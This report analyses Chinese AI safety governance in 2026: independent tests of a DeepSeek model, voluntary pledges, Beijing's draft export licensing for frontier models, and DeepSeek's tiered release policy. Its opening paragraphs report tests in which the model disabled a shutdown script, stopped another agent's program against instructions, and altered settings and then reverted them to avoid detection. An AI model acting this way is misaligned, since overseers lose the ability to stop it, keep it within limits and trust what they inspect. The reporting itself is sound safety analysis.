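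The model disabled the shutdown in 39 percent of the trials. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2.56 percent. This suggests the model was mostly trying to finish its work and treated the script as an obstacle. Fangcun did not claim that it consciously wanted to survive. The distinction might still not matter to a user if the model kept running after someone had tried to stop it.

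In a longer task, the model stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere. In other trials, it changed the computer's settings to get around a restriction and then changed them back, so an inspector who looked only at the end might have missed it. Fangcun found the new model safer than earlier V4 versions in several respects, including blackmail scenarios and the use of dangerous tools.

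Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. It used the public API between 4 and 25 October. DeepSeek released the model on 17 October, so the earliest runs were presumably of the older versions that Fangcun used for comparison. The study's main weakness, which Fangcun itself pointed out, is that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested and may behave differently in normal use.

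Models developed outside China behave this way too. Palisade Research has reported that other AI models also resist shutdown, and The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) presents the deception found in Chinese agents as the same trait that had raised alarm about American ones. Chinese and American models differ more clearly in their resistance to jailbreaking, at least for the DeepSeek models of 2025.

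Reports of real misuse are scarcer and vaguer than these test results. Check Point, an Israeli security company, reported in February 2025 that criminals were moving from ChatGPT to DeepSeek and Qwen to produce malicious material. Such reports show that criminals try the models, but not how much damage they do or whether another model would have worked as well. Misuse of privately run copies is also likely to go unnoticed.

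The tests support the criticism that several leading Chinese models have had weak safeguards. They do not show that any of these models gives a novice real help with a weapon of mass destruction, and the best Chinese models were still well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks in mid-2026. Whether a developer was wrong to release a model depends on the model's abilities as well as its safeguards, and weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable.

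### What the evidence implies for unchecked pledges

Seven of the nine companies in SemiAnalysis's count signed the AIIA commitments, all but Moonshot and StepFun. The signatories promised to red-team models before release and to tell the public about their limits and risks. The low disclosure figures do not prove that anyone broke these promises, because a company may red-team in private and describe a model's limits in a service agreement without publishing any test results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell companies that take the pledge seriously from those that ignore it, and customers and foreign governments have little reason to treat them differently.

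No Chinese body has yet filled this gap. CAICT collected companies' own accounts and postponed checking them. Singer and colleagues wrote that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. Fangcun has shown that a domestic group can publish unflattering findings about a well-known Chinese company, but it tests through a public API, so it can examine only models that are already on sale.

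Foreign institutes face the same limit. AISI could test OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude before release because the developers let it. Its list of publications includes no such test of a Chinese model. The institutes' report on K3 came out a week after the hosted launch, and they could not make Moonshot wait for a fuller assessment before publishing the weights.

Publicity has had some effect in cases where pledges had none. Mindgard waited almost seven weeks after first warning Moonshot before it published, and Moonshot took up the matter only when a broadcaster called. Moonshot had signed neither pledge, so its delay broke no promise. A researcher with a similar finding about DeepSeek or Alibaba would hardly be better off, because the AIIA text sets no deadline for signatories to reply.

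## July to December 2026: Beijing moves to license exports of its strongest models

In July 2026, while Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights of Kimi K3, Chinese officials were discussing whether the country's most advanced models should be available abroad. In October the Commerce Ministry published a draft rule that would require a licence to export them. Unlike the voluntary pledges, the rule would let the government stop a transfer by refusing a licence. But it would not restrict hosted access, and permission for open-weight release would be almost automatic.

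### The July meetings

Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had been meeting technology companies over the previous month to discuss limits on foreign access to Chinese AI models. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu took part, according to the report, which The Straits Times published as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The report relies on three unnamed people. Two said the limits could apply to both closed and open models, though perhaps only to future ones. One said officials had also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. The October announcement contains neither idea.

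The ministry wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and promising start-ups, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the ministry was consulting chip companies as well as AI developers.

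Beijing had just blocked one such purchase. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta announced that it would buy the company for 2 to 2.5 billion dollars, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 南风窗. Stopping this transfer of technology abroad required a special investigation, and the planning commission ordered the parties to cancel the deal in April 2026. In August Manus announced that it was independent again.

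Two of Reuters' sources said that Chinese authorities also feared the United States might use Mythos, an Anthropic model designed for cybersecurity, against China. In June Washington had ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but in early July only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos. Limiting Chinese exports would not prevent the United States from using Mythos against China, but the American order gave Beijing a recent example of a government restricting foreign access to a model.

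At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had already proposed a stricter system for open-source AI. It would require a simple filing for basic tools and a security review for more advanced ones. The most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or restricted to domestic use. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary. The Commerce Ministry did not adopt the last part of the proposal. Xi Jinping had praised open source in a speech in Shanghai ten days after the Reuters report, and a ban on publishing the best models would have been hard to reconcile with that speech.

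### The draft catalogue and the duty already in force

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry (商务部) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) lists 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The others are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

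The catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts a longer list of others, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the 2025 edition. Companies need a licence to export anything on the restricted list. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six of the AI technologies on the banned list and 17 on the restricted one. The firm stresses that these are proposals and that companies can't yet rely on the exemptions.

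The ministries appear not to have adopted the new catalogue by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a note the Korean law firm Yulchon posted on 1 December, still treats the final scope as undecided. This is weak evidence, since the firm may have written the note before the consultation closed.

One duty took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreign owner take control of it. The duty also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to journalists, which ITHome reprinted.

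Registration lets the ministry track what is leaving the country, but exporters do not need its approval. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary duty of this kind, and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license. ChinaTalk also notes that a deal like the Manus sale would in future need an export licence, even if the company had moved abroad first.

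### Which models the draft covers

The main entry for large models covers their "core technology". This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A company would need a licence to export any of these if the model met one of three tests:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
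- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten.

Meeting any one of the tests is enough. The first uses the same figure as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and California's law on frontier developers. ChinaTalk, drawing on estimates by Epoch AI, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached that figure. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the Chinese threshold but twice the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

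ChinaTalk lists four models that the size test already covers: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. More will probably follow, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters. But a developer could avoid the licence by building a model with just under two trillion parameters.

The ranking test is much vaguer. It refers to public evaluations by leading Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industry platforms, but names none of them. These evaluations may rank models by overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the test uses a model's ranking at the time of export. A model could therefore need a licence in March but not in June because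 competitors had overtaken it. It could also need one because it ranked highly for safety, which would be an odd reason to restrict it if the only aim were to contain dangerous models.

A separate entry concerns training on "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Accounts disagree about how this condition combines with the three tests. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the restricted models as those trained on important data that also have at least two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats the data condition and the three tests as separate triggers, and Akin also lists them separately.

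Under Bloomberg's reading, a company could freely export a three-trillion-parameter model trained without important data, whereas the lawyers think the model's size alone would require a licence. The lawyers' reading is more convincing because they explain how the exceptions to the data condition work. The condition does not apply if the important data was lawfully available to the public. Nor does it apply if the company took the necessary security measures and the important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, did not substantially improve research capability in the core technology of the field concerned, and does not reappear in the model's answers. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, these exceptions do not exempt a model from the compute, size and ranking tests.

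Some technologies would be banned from export altogether. They include AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to avoid detection, if it meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ban would also cover large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built for sensitive government or military use. AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence instead. Defenders use such tools to repair their own systems, so a complete ban would also cut off legitimate foreign customers.

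### The same model by different routes

Whether a company needs a licence also depends on how it offers the model abroad. The Commerce Ministry mainly looks at whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Hosted access from servers in China does not count as a transfer, because the weights stay there.

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
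| Access through an API, app or website to a model running in China | No export licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence required; automatic approval may be available |
| Private delivery of the weights to a foreign customer or cloud company | Licence required |
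| First open release of the weights | Automatic licence or similar easier procedure |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Technology already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper is exempt, but the exemption cannot cover a model's initial release because the model is not yet public. The ministry instead lists open-source release among the exports that qualify for automatic licensing. According to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry intends such exports to go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them.

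The automatic procedure applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish an attack tool that the draft bans. If someone had already published the tool, however, the public-domain exemption would apply, as it does to every AI entry in the draft.

### How the tests apply to DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly six times its active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The factor is six because, for each token, each active parameter takes about two operations to produce the model's prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

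"Active" matters because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the network into specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

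That is about one-thirtieth of the compute threshold, and the model's total size is about a third of the two trillion parameters in the size test. If DeepSeek finished a new model with the same figures today, it could publish the weights or share them privately with a foreign bank without a licence, as long as the model was outside the top ten and the data condition did not apply to it. V3 itself is exempt in any case because its weights are already public.

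Kimi K3 meets the size test regardless of its compute. *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives it 2.8 trillion parameters. The article contains an error elsewhere, attributing Anthropic's Mythos 5 to OpenAI, but ChinaTalk and 南风窗 also put K3 above two trillion.

The published weights of K3 would stay free of control, but Moonshot would need a licence to export its unpublished training code. If Moonshot then built a successor of the same size, it could sell access from servers in China without a licence, and it could publish the weights after getting an automatic licence. To give the weights privately to an American cloud company, it would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry could refuse. But once Moonshot had published the weights, the cloud company could download them like anyone else. The ordinary licence would therefore restrict closed models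 most.

The ministry needed a size test as well as a compute test because a compute test alone would miss models like Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The name indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters, of which 95 billion are active. A model like that would reach 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 175 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have good reason to build models that are large in total but need relatively little compute to train and run.

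At 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls below the size test, but 南风窗 considers it one of the world's top ten models, which would be enough to require a licence. It is exempt because DeepSeek has already published the weights. ERNIE 5.0 is not exempt because Baidu has kept it closed, though foreign customers could still use it through an API.

### What companies gained and what they feared

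Little is known about what the companies asked for in the meetings. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu did not answer Reuters' questions. The Commerce Ministry says it listened to the main companies before it published the draft, and it gives three examples of how it took account of the industry's needs: most entries have specific technical limits, some exports qualify for easier procedures, and the ministries will remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated. The companies may well have asked for these provisions, but the ministry also has an interest in presenting its rule as one they helped to shape.

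The easier procedures would help Chinese firms abroad. Besides open release and a company's own cloud, they cover Chinese-run computing centres in other countries, overseas chip manufacturing, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. Without them, a developer that rents out computing power in Malaysia or has its chips made abroad could need a full licence for ordinary business.

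Partnerships with foreign companies are more exposed to the new requirements. Alex Colville, now an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that the requirements could delay or prevent deals to offer the best open Chinese models through global cloud providers. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports that he has doubts about how the fast procedure for open-source technology would work. A cloud company can download weights after their release, but it may need the files and technical help in advance to offer the model on the first day. This is a practical concern for at least Zhipu, which already sells through Amazon's cloud service.

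ChinaTalk expects companies to rush to release models that exceed the thresholds before the catalogue takes effect, because weights published by then will already be in the public domain. The promise of automatic licences weakens that incentive, but developers that doubt the promise would still have reason to rush. Developers that rush are also more likely to skip safety tests, so the draft could briefly increase the risks of open release.

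Foreign users fear instead that they will lose access to new versions of China's open models, though copies they have already downloaded will keep working. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off these models, but is not doing so. She thinks that if it did, the start-ups and research institutions outside China that depend on them would suffer even more than the Chinese industry.

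### A strategic asset or a safety risk

Observers differ more about how unusual the draft is than about why Beijing wants it. 南风窗 describes the listed technologies as core national assets and sees the draft as the start of a stage in which technological sovereignty comes first. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance" and pointed out that it covers fields where China has a growing edge. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) call it a routine update, but one that should stop core technology from flowing abroad.

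The draft's contents support this view, because nearly all the technologies it covers have commercial or political value, while only some are obviously dangerous. Besides large models, it covers designs for advanced AI and memory chips, the technology behind clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, and high-performing translation systems for Chinese minority languages. It also restricts agents that can reliably break a job into at least 20 steps or choose among at least 200 outside tools.

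The ministry gives safety as its first reason. It warns that terrorists or other non-state groups could use AI attack tools against infrastructure and government systems, and says it wants to keep AI under human control. The ban on tools that write and disguise malicious code fits this explanation well, as does a ban elsewhere in the draft on exporting methods for making pathogens more dangerous, because both restrict something for the harm a buyer could do with it.

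Safety is a much weaker explanation for the rule on large models. None of the three tests covers whether a model can help make a weapon, and a criminal abroad could still use a restricted model through its API. The draft also makes it easier to publish the weights for everyone than to deliver them privately to one hospital. A government that mainly feared misuse would presumably do the opposite, because it could vet the hospital but not everyone who downloads a public file. The draft makes more sense if Beijing wants the influence that open models bring but also wants to keep rivals from acquiring the companies and methods behind them.

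The plan to drop outdated technologies could serve either a commercial or a safety purpose. An old model no longer provides a commercial lead worth protecting, and restricting a dangerous model achieves less once foreign developers offer equally capable ones.

The large companies may also have got roughly the rule they wanted. ByteDance mainly offers its Doubao models as a hosted service, so the draft would barely affect that business. Alibaba can install Qwen on its own cloud abroad and hope for automatic approval, while a younger developer without foreign data centres would have to rely on partners and ordinary licences. This advantage doesn't show that the large companies obtained it by lobbying, because officials who wanted Chinese AI to sell abroad could have chosen the same exemptions on their own.

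### Binding on companies but closed to foreign inspectors

Once the ministries adopt it, the catalogue will be a binding rule on frontier models. It rests on the Foreign Trade Law, under which a company may not export restricted technology without a licence. Its restrictions depend partly on a model's capability, as the thresholds in the Seoul commitments were meant to. But the Seoul text requires a developer to consider whether it can keep severe risks below an intolerable level, while the catalogue requires it to get the ministry's permission to move technology across a border. A developer could therefore offer a dangerous model throughout China without that permission. Some companies began holding models back for their own reasons from August 2026, though the draft would not have required them to.

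Exporters must register with the Chinese state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. The announcement does not require them to report safety tests, and it gives no foreign body access to the information they register. Foreign testing organisations' rankings can help place a model in the world's top ten and so bring it under control, but the organisations have no say in whether it may leave China.

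The rule could make foreign testing harder. The British and American institutes could still examine a hosted model through its API, as they did with K3. But if Moonshot gave them the unpublished weights of K3's successor to run on their own computers before release, it would be exporting restricted technology. The ministry lists joint research among the easier cases but does not mention safety testing, so Moonshot might need a licence from Beijing before the institutes could begin.

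## August to December 2026: Chinese developers begin to hold models back

The Commerce Ministry's draft would let a developer publish the weights of almost any model after a quick, automatic licence. Between August and November 2026, Zhipu, Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba nevertheless limited their strongest models or took precautions with them before any export rule required it. In December DeepSeek published general rules for its future releases. These rules are closer to the thresholds of the Seoul commitments than anything in the AIIA text DeepSeek had signed two years earlier.

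### What Zhipu, Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba did

Ding and Anderson, who described the four companies' releases for Bloomberg in November, report that Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the model's weights in August. The warnings presumably gave those organisations time to fix the vulnerabilities before anyone could download the model, but they would have been little help against flaws Zhipu had not found. Ding and Anderson do not report that Zhipu weakened the model itself.

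Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

A developer can reduce a model's offensive ability by leaving attack code and hacking guides out of the training data, or by training a finished model to do badly at offensive tasks. The first method is usually harder for a user to undo. Ding and Anderson do not say which method the companies used. Li Xiaojian, the founder of the safety group Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material was a good balance between cost and effectiveness but could not eliminate the risk. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, so a model that knows less about attacks may also be less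 useful for repairs. The companies' recent models were reportedly better at defence and worse at attack, but it is hard to tell how much either ability changed without scores from before and after.

Alibaba also scaled down offensive abilities, and it released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so customers can use the full model only as a hosted service. Alibaba had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, and it continues to release smaller models openly. On 4 December TechNode reported the open release of Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time.

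### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek's document is twelve pages long, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), and its title calls it a summary of the company's policy on systemic risk. DeepSeek uses "systemic risk" and "frontier risk" for the same thing, the large-scale harm that the most advanced general-purpose models might cause, as 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) shows. The policy covers four areas:

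- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion or deception to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with a set of frontier models that includes closed ones. It then places the model in one of three tiers based on the results.

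| Tier in a risk area | The model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis, committee approval and a documented safety margin |

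A red-line analysis estimates the risk that remains after safeguards and compares it with the level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The difference between the two is the safety margin. At L3, DeepSeek keeps the weights closed unless it has recorded internally that the margin is sufficient. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with the release. It can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

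DeepSeek plans to test what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the safeguards work. The distinction between ability and tendency matters most for loss of control. For example, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so presents a different risk from one that deceives them unprompted. DeepSeek's policy also considers which resources a model can use and where people will run it.

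DeepSeek decides separately on hosted access and on releasing the weights. Exame (2026) notes that approval for the website or API does not cover a public download. Before an open release, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without its hosted service's protective filters, because a downloaded copy will not have them. DeepSeek writes that it seldom has to decide whether to release a model at all, and more often has to decide which channel to use and on what conditions.

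A new ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the release of weights for any model that reaches L2 or L3. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when it considers them necessary. Including so many teams should make it harder for one team to overlook a problem. But every permanent member works for DeepSeek, and the product team has an interest in launching models.

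### A cyber-frontier model under the policy

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that equals the best closed models at cyberattacks but falls short of the best open models in the other three areas. It would be rated L3 for cyber and L1 for chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control. As Inc. Russia explains, the policy applies its strictest conditions when a model reaches the frontier in any one area, so this model would face them despite its three L1 ratings.

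British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack. DeepSeek is not known to use this test, but the results can show how the comparison might work. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. If those were still the best open and closed scores, a model averaging step 10 would be L1 for cyber, one averaging step 20 would be L2, and the hypothetical model, at step 29, would be L3.

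DeepSeek would then carry out the red-line analysis. For an open release, it should count only safeguards that remain in the downloaded files, such as leaving attack code out of the training data, and not account bans or server filters. The red line might be, for example, a model that could guide a person with no hacking experience through an attack on a hospital network. If testers found that the model could do this, DeepSeek would have to keep the weights closed. If the person still needed an expert's help at several difficult steps, the model might fall short of the red line, but DeepSeek would have to judge whether the margin was large enough.

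DeepSeek could instead reduce the model's cyber ability and test it again. A fall from step 29 to step 20 would move the model to L2, where it would still need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval but not a documented margin. The original model could go through a separate assessment for hosted access, where DeepSeek can filter requests and close accounts. The likely result would be a model that customers could pay to use but not download.

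Switching off the service's filters shows how a downloaded model behaves as published, but attackers can also retrain a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Neither 刘 nor TechNode mentions DeepSeek retraining a copy this way and testing it, which is an important gap in the reported testing. Without such tests, the red-line analysis could overestimate the protection from refusals that a user can easily remove.

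### A threshold that moves with competitors

The tiers depend on other companies' models, so a model's tier can change while the model stays the same. If Moonshot published the weights of a model that reached step 30, DeepSeek's model at step 29 would drop from L3 to L1 for cyber and no longer need a red-line analysis.

This is reasonable in that withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download a better one elsewhere, and it deprives legitimate users of the benefits. But the argument is weaker when many developers rely on it. One careless release would lower the requirements for everyone else using the same rule, and each new model would give attackers another option, perhaps one that is cheaper to run or easier to retrain. A fixed threshold, such as the ability to complete a particular attack without expert help, would still apply however many competitors had crossed it.

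The red lines could set a fixed limit, but only at L2 and L3. At L1 the policy requires an "applicable" safety assessment, which may be less demanding. The L1 rule is therefore safest while the strongest open model is still fairly harmless.

The tiers also depend on how fast the leading closed models improve. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to work on safeguards. Delays like this would let DeepSeek reach the frontier sooner, where its own strictest rule applies. The frontier may also be hard to measure, because Anthropic offers Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. DeepSeek may have to compare its models with published scores from tests it can't repeat.

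### Comparison with the Seoul duties

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but its policy does much of what they require.

| Seoul duty | DeepSeek's policy | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | Tests of ability, tendencies and safeguards | Any results DeepSeek publishes, but not whether it ran every test before release |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Published tiers; red lines that depend on expert judgement | Whether a published model belongs in the tier that DeepSeek gave it |
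| Hold back if the risk remains too high | A promise not to go ahead with the release | Whether the weights are public, but not the size of the margin |
| Give people responsibility and resources | An ethics committee of at least seven | Little beyond DeepSeek's own account |
| Publish the framework | A twelve-page summary | The text, and any later changes to it |
| Consider outside evaluations | Outside experts when the committee wants them | Any evaluation that DeepSeek or the evaluator publishes |

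DeepSeek has therefore published the kind of policy that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised when they joined the Seoul commitments and, at last report, had not produced. The Seoul text also requires a company to stop developing a model if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold, but the reported steps in DeepSeek's policy all concern release. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before deciding whether to release it, and thieves could steal the weights during that time.

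The red lines leave DeepSeek the most discretion. In a passage quoted by Actualno, the company says they come mainly from expert judgement and an international discussion that is still taking shape. DeepSeek also acknowledges that experts disagree, according to Delo.ua's *DeepSeek обмежить доступ до своїх найпотужніших моделей ШІ через ризик кібератак* (2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal. That is an honest description of the science, but two competent committees could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model. 刘, TechNode and Exame all explain the tiers, but none reports where a red line lies in any area.

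An outsider could catch some breaches. If DeepSeek published a model as L1 for cyber, a foreign institute could download it, run the same tests on its competitors and show that it belonged in L3. But DeepSeek could answer that it had recorded a safety margin, which outsiders couldn't check because the record is internal. Checking is even harder when the weights stay closed. Fangcun's Li told the Global Times in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that researchers have less opportunity to examine closed models. Outsiders would therefore be least able to examine the models that DeepSeek considers too dangerous to publish, unless it gave testers special access.

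DeepSeek took a step toward such checks by commissioning Concordia AI to assess the systemic risks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the assessment on 25 November, according to 智东西. Concordia is a separate specialist organisation, so its assessment is more credible than one by DeepSeek's own staff, but DeepSeek still chose the evaluator. A requirement to let somebody else choose, or to publish unfavourable results, would be a stronger commitment.

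The policy also promises a model card for every general-purpose release and a technical report where appropriate. A card helps only if it contains safety results. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the company because its documentation for V3.2 mentioned no pre-release safety tests. The newsletter acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests privately, as an anonymous source had told the South China Morning Post three months earlier. The next few model cards will show whether DeepSeek now publishes its safety results.

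### Similarities to the European code of practice

DeepSeek's four areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code's safety and security chapter lists cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. DeepSeek's list omits radiological and nuclear risks.

Some of the wording is similar too. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of a model's "high-impact capabilities", and DeepSeek's policy concerns risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities" (高影响力双重用途能力), according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. Under the code, companies should consider a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, sort risks into tiers and leave a safety margin, and all three ideas appear in DeepSeek's policy.

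A link with the code is only an inference, however, because neither 刘 nor IT之家 reports that DeepSeek cites European law. 数码风物志 (2026), in *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？*, says that DeepSeek drew on version 2.0 of the risk framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. The article carries a notice that AI generated it, so it is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the framework uses red lines and groups biological and chemical dangers without nuclear ones, as DeepSeek does. The lab was also still developing the work in February 2026, when Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published a new analysis of frontier risks in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. DeepSeek could have used both the code and the framework, and researchers in China and Europe had been reading much of the same work.

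The code's safety chapter calls for more than DeepSeek promises. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter is meant for providers of the most advanced models on the EU market. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for companies with sections on independent evaluators, reports on each model, risks from internal use and readiness for serious incidents. DeepSeek's model cards roughly correspond to the reports on each model, but under the code a company must send its report to the EU's AI Office. DeepSeek's policy, as reported, gives no regulator a comparable role.

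### How far the AI Act reaches

The AI Act treats a public download as placing a model on the EU market, so it can apply to a Chinese company that gives its weights away as well as to one that sells API access. A developer can try to exclude European users through its licence, but the MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1 does not exclude them.

The Act's heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which it presumes above a certain level of training compute. The largest Chinese training runs exceed that level. DeepSeek-V3 falls below it, but the European Commission can still designate such a model if its abilities or reach justify it. The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks and appoint a representative in the EU, even if the weights are open. Models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

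The Commission has more power over Chinese developers that do business in Europe. Alibaba has cloud data centres there and ByteDance runs TikTok there, so both have European business to protect. A fine would be harder to collect from a developer with few European assets. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. For open weights, such an order would mostly affect official download pages and companies that host the model, because private copies would remain.

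### Why the companies changed course

Foreign law could explain part of DeepSeek's policy, although no company has given it as its reason. DeepSeek published the policy four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and such a document would be useful to a developer that expected questions from the AI Office. Delo.ua reports that DeepSeek describes its rules as precautionary commitments for the period before the world has settled regulation, and says it will revise them as international agreements develop. In August 2026 the White House was considering bans on specific Chinese open models, which it preferred to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The threat of a selective ban also gives a company reason to make its own model look safer than its competitors'.

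The export draft is a better explanation for the reduced cyber abilities. A developer could worry that regulators might class a general-purpose model with strong offensive skills among the attack tools that the draft bans, and could weaken those skills to reduce that risk. Ding and Anderson connect the companies' changes to the draft. Tencent released Hy4 within about a month of the draft, which was enough time to retrain a finished model but probably not to rebuild it from different data.

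The draft does not fully explain why developers held models back. Zhipu took its precautions with GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the ministry published the draft, although the company had taken part in the talks that led to it. The draft also did not require Alibaba to close its flagship, since an automatic licence would probably have been available. Companies may have been responding to broader signals instead. The planning commission said in early November that it was speeding up safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Xi's support for open source in July was only one of four points he made about AI. Developers could not be sure how long that support would protect them.

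The simplest explanation for why companies weakened one particular ability is that they thought it was dangerous. In October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Concern about real attacks fits Zhipu's warnings to vulnerable organisations particularly well, because the warnings would bring in little money and an export licence would not depend on them. It also fits DeepSeek's broad policy, which covers manipulation and loss of control, subjects that have little to do with the draft's restrictions on large models. However, none of the companies is known to have published a test result showing that its model had become too dangerous to release unchanged, so it is difficult to tell whether they feared an attack or being blamed for one.

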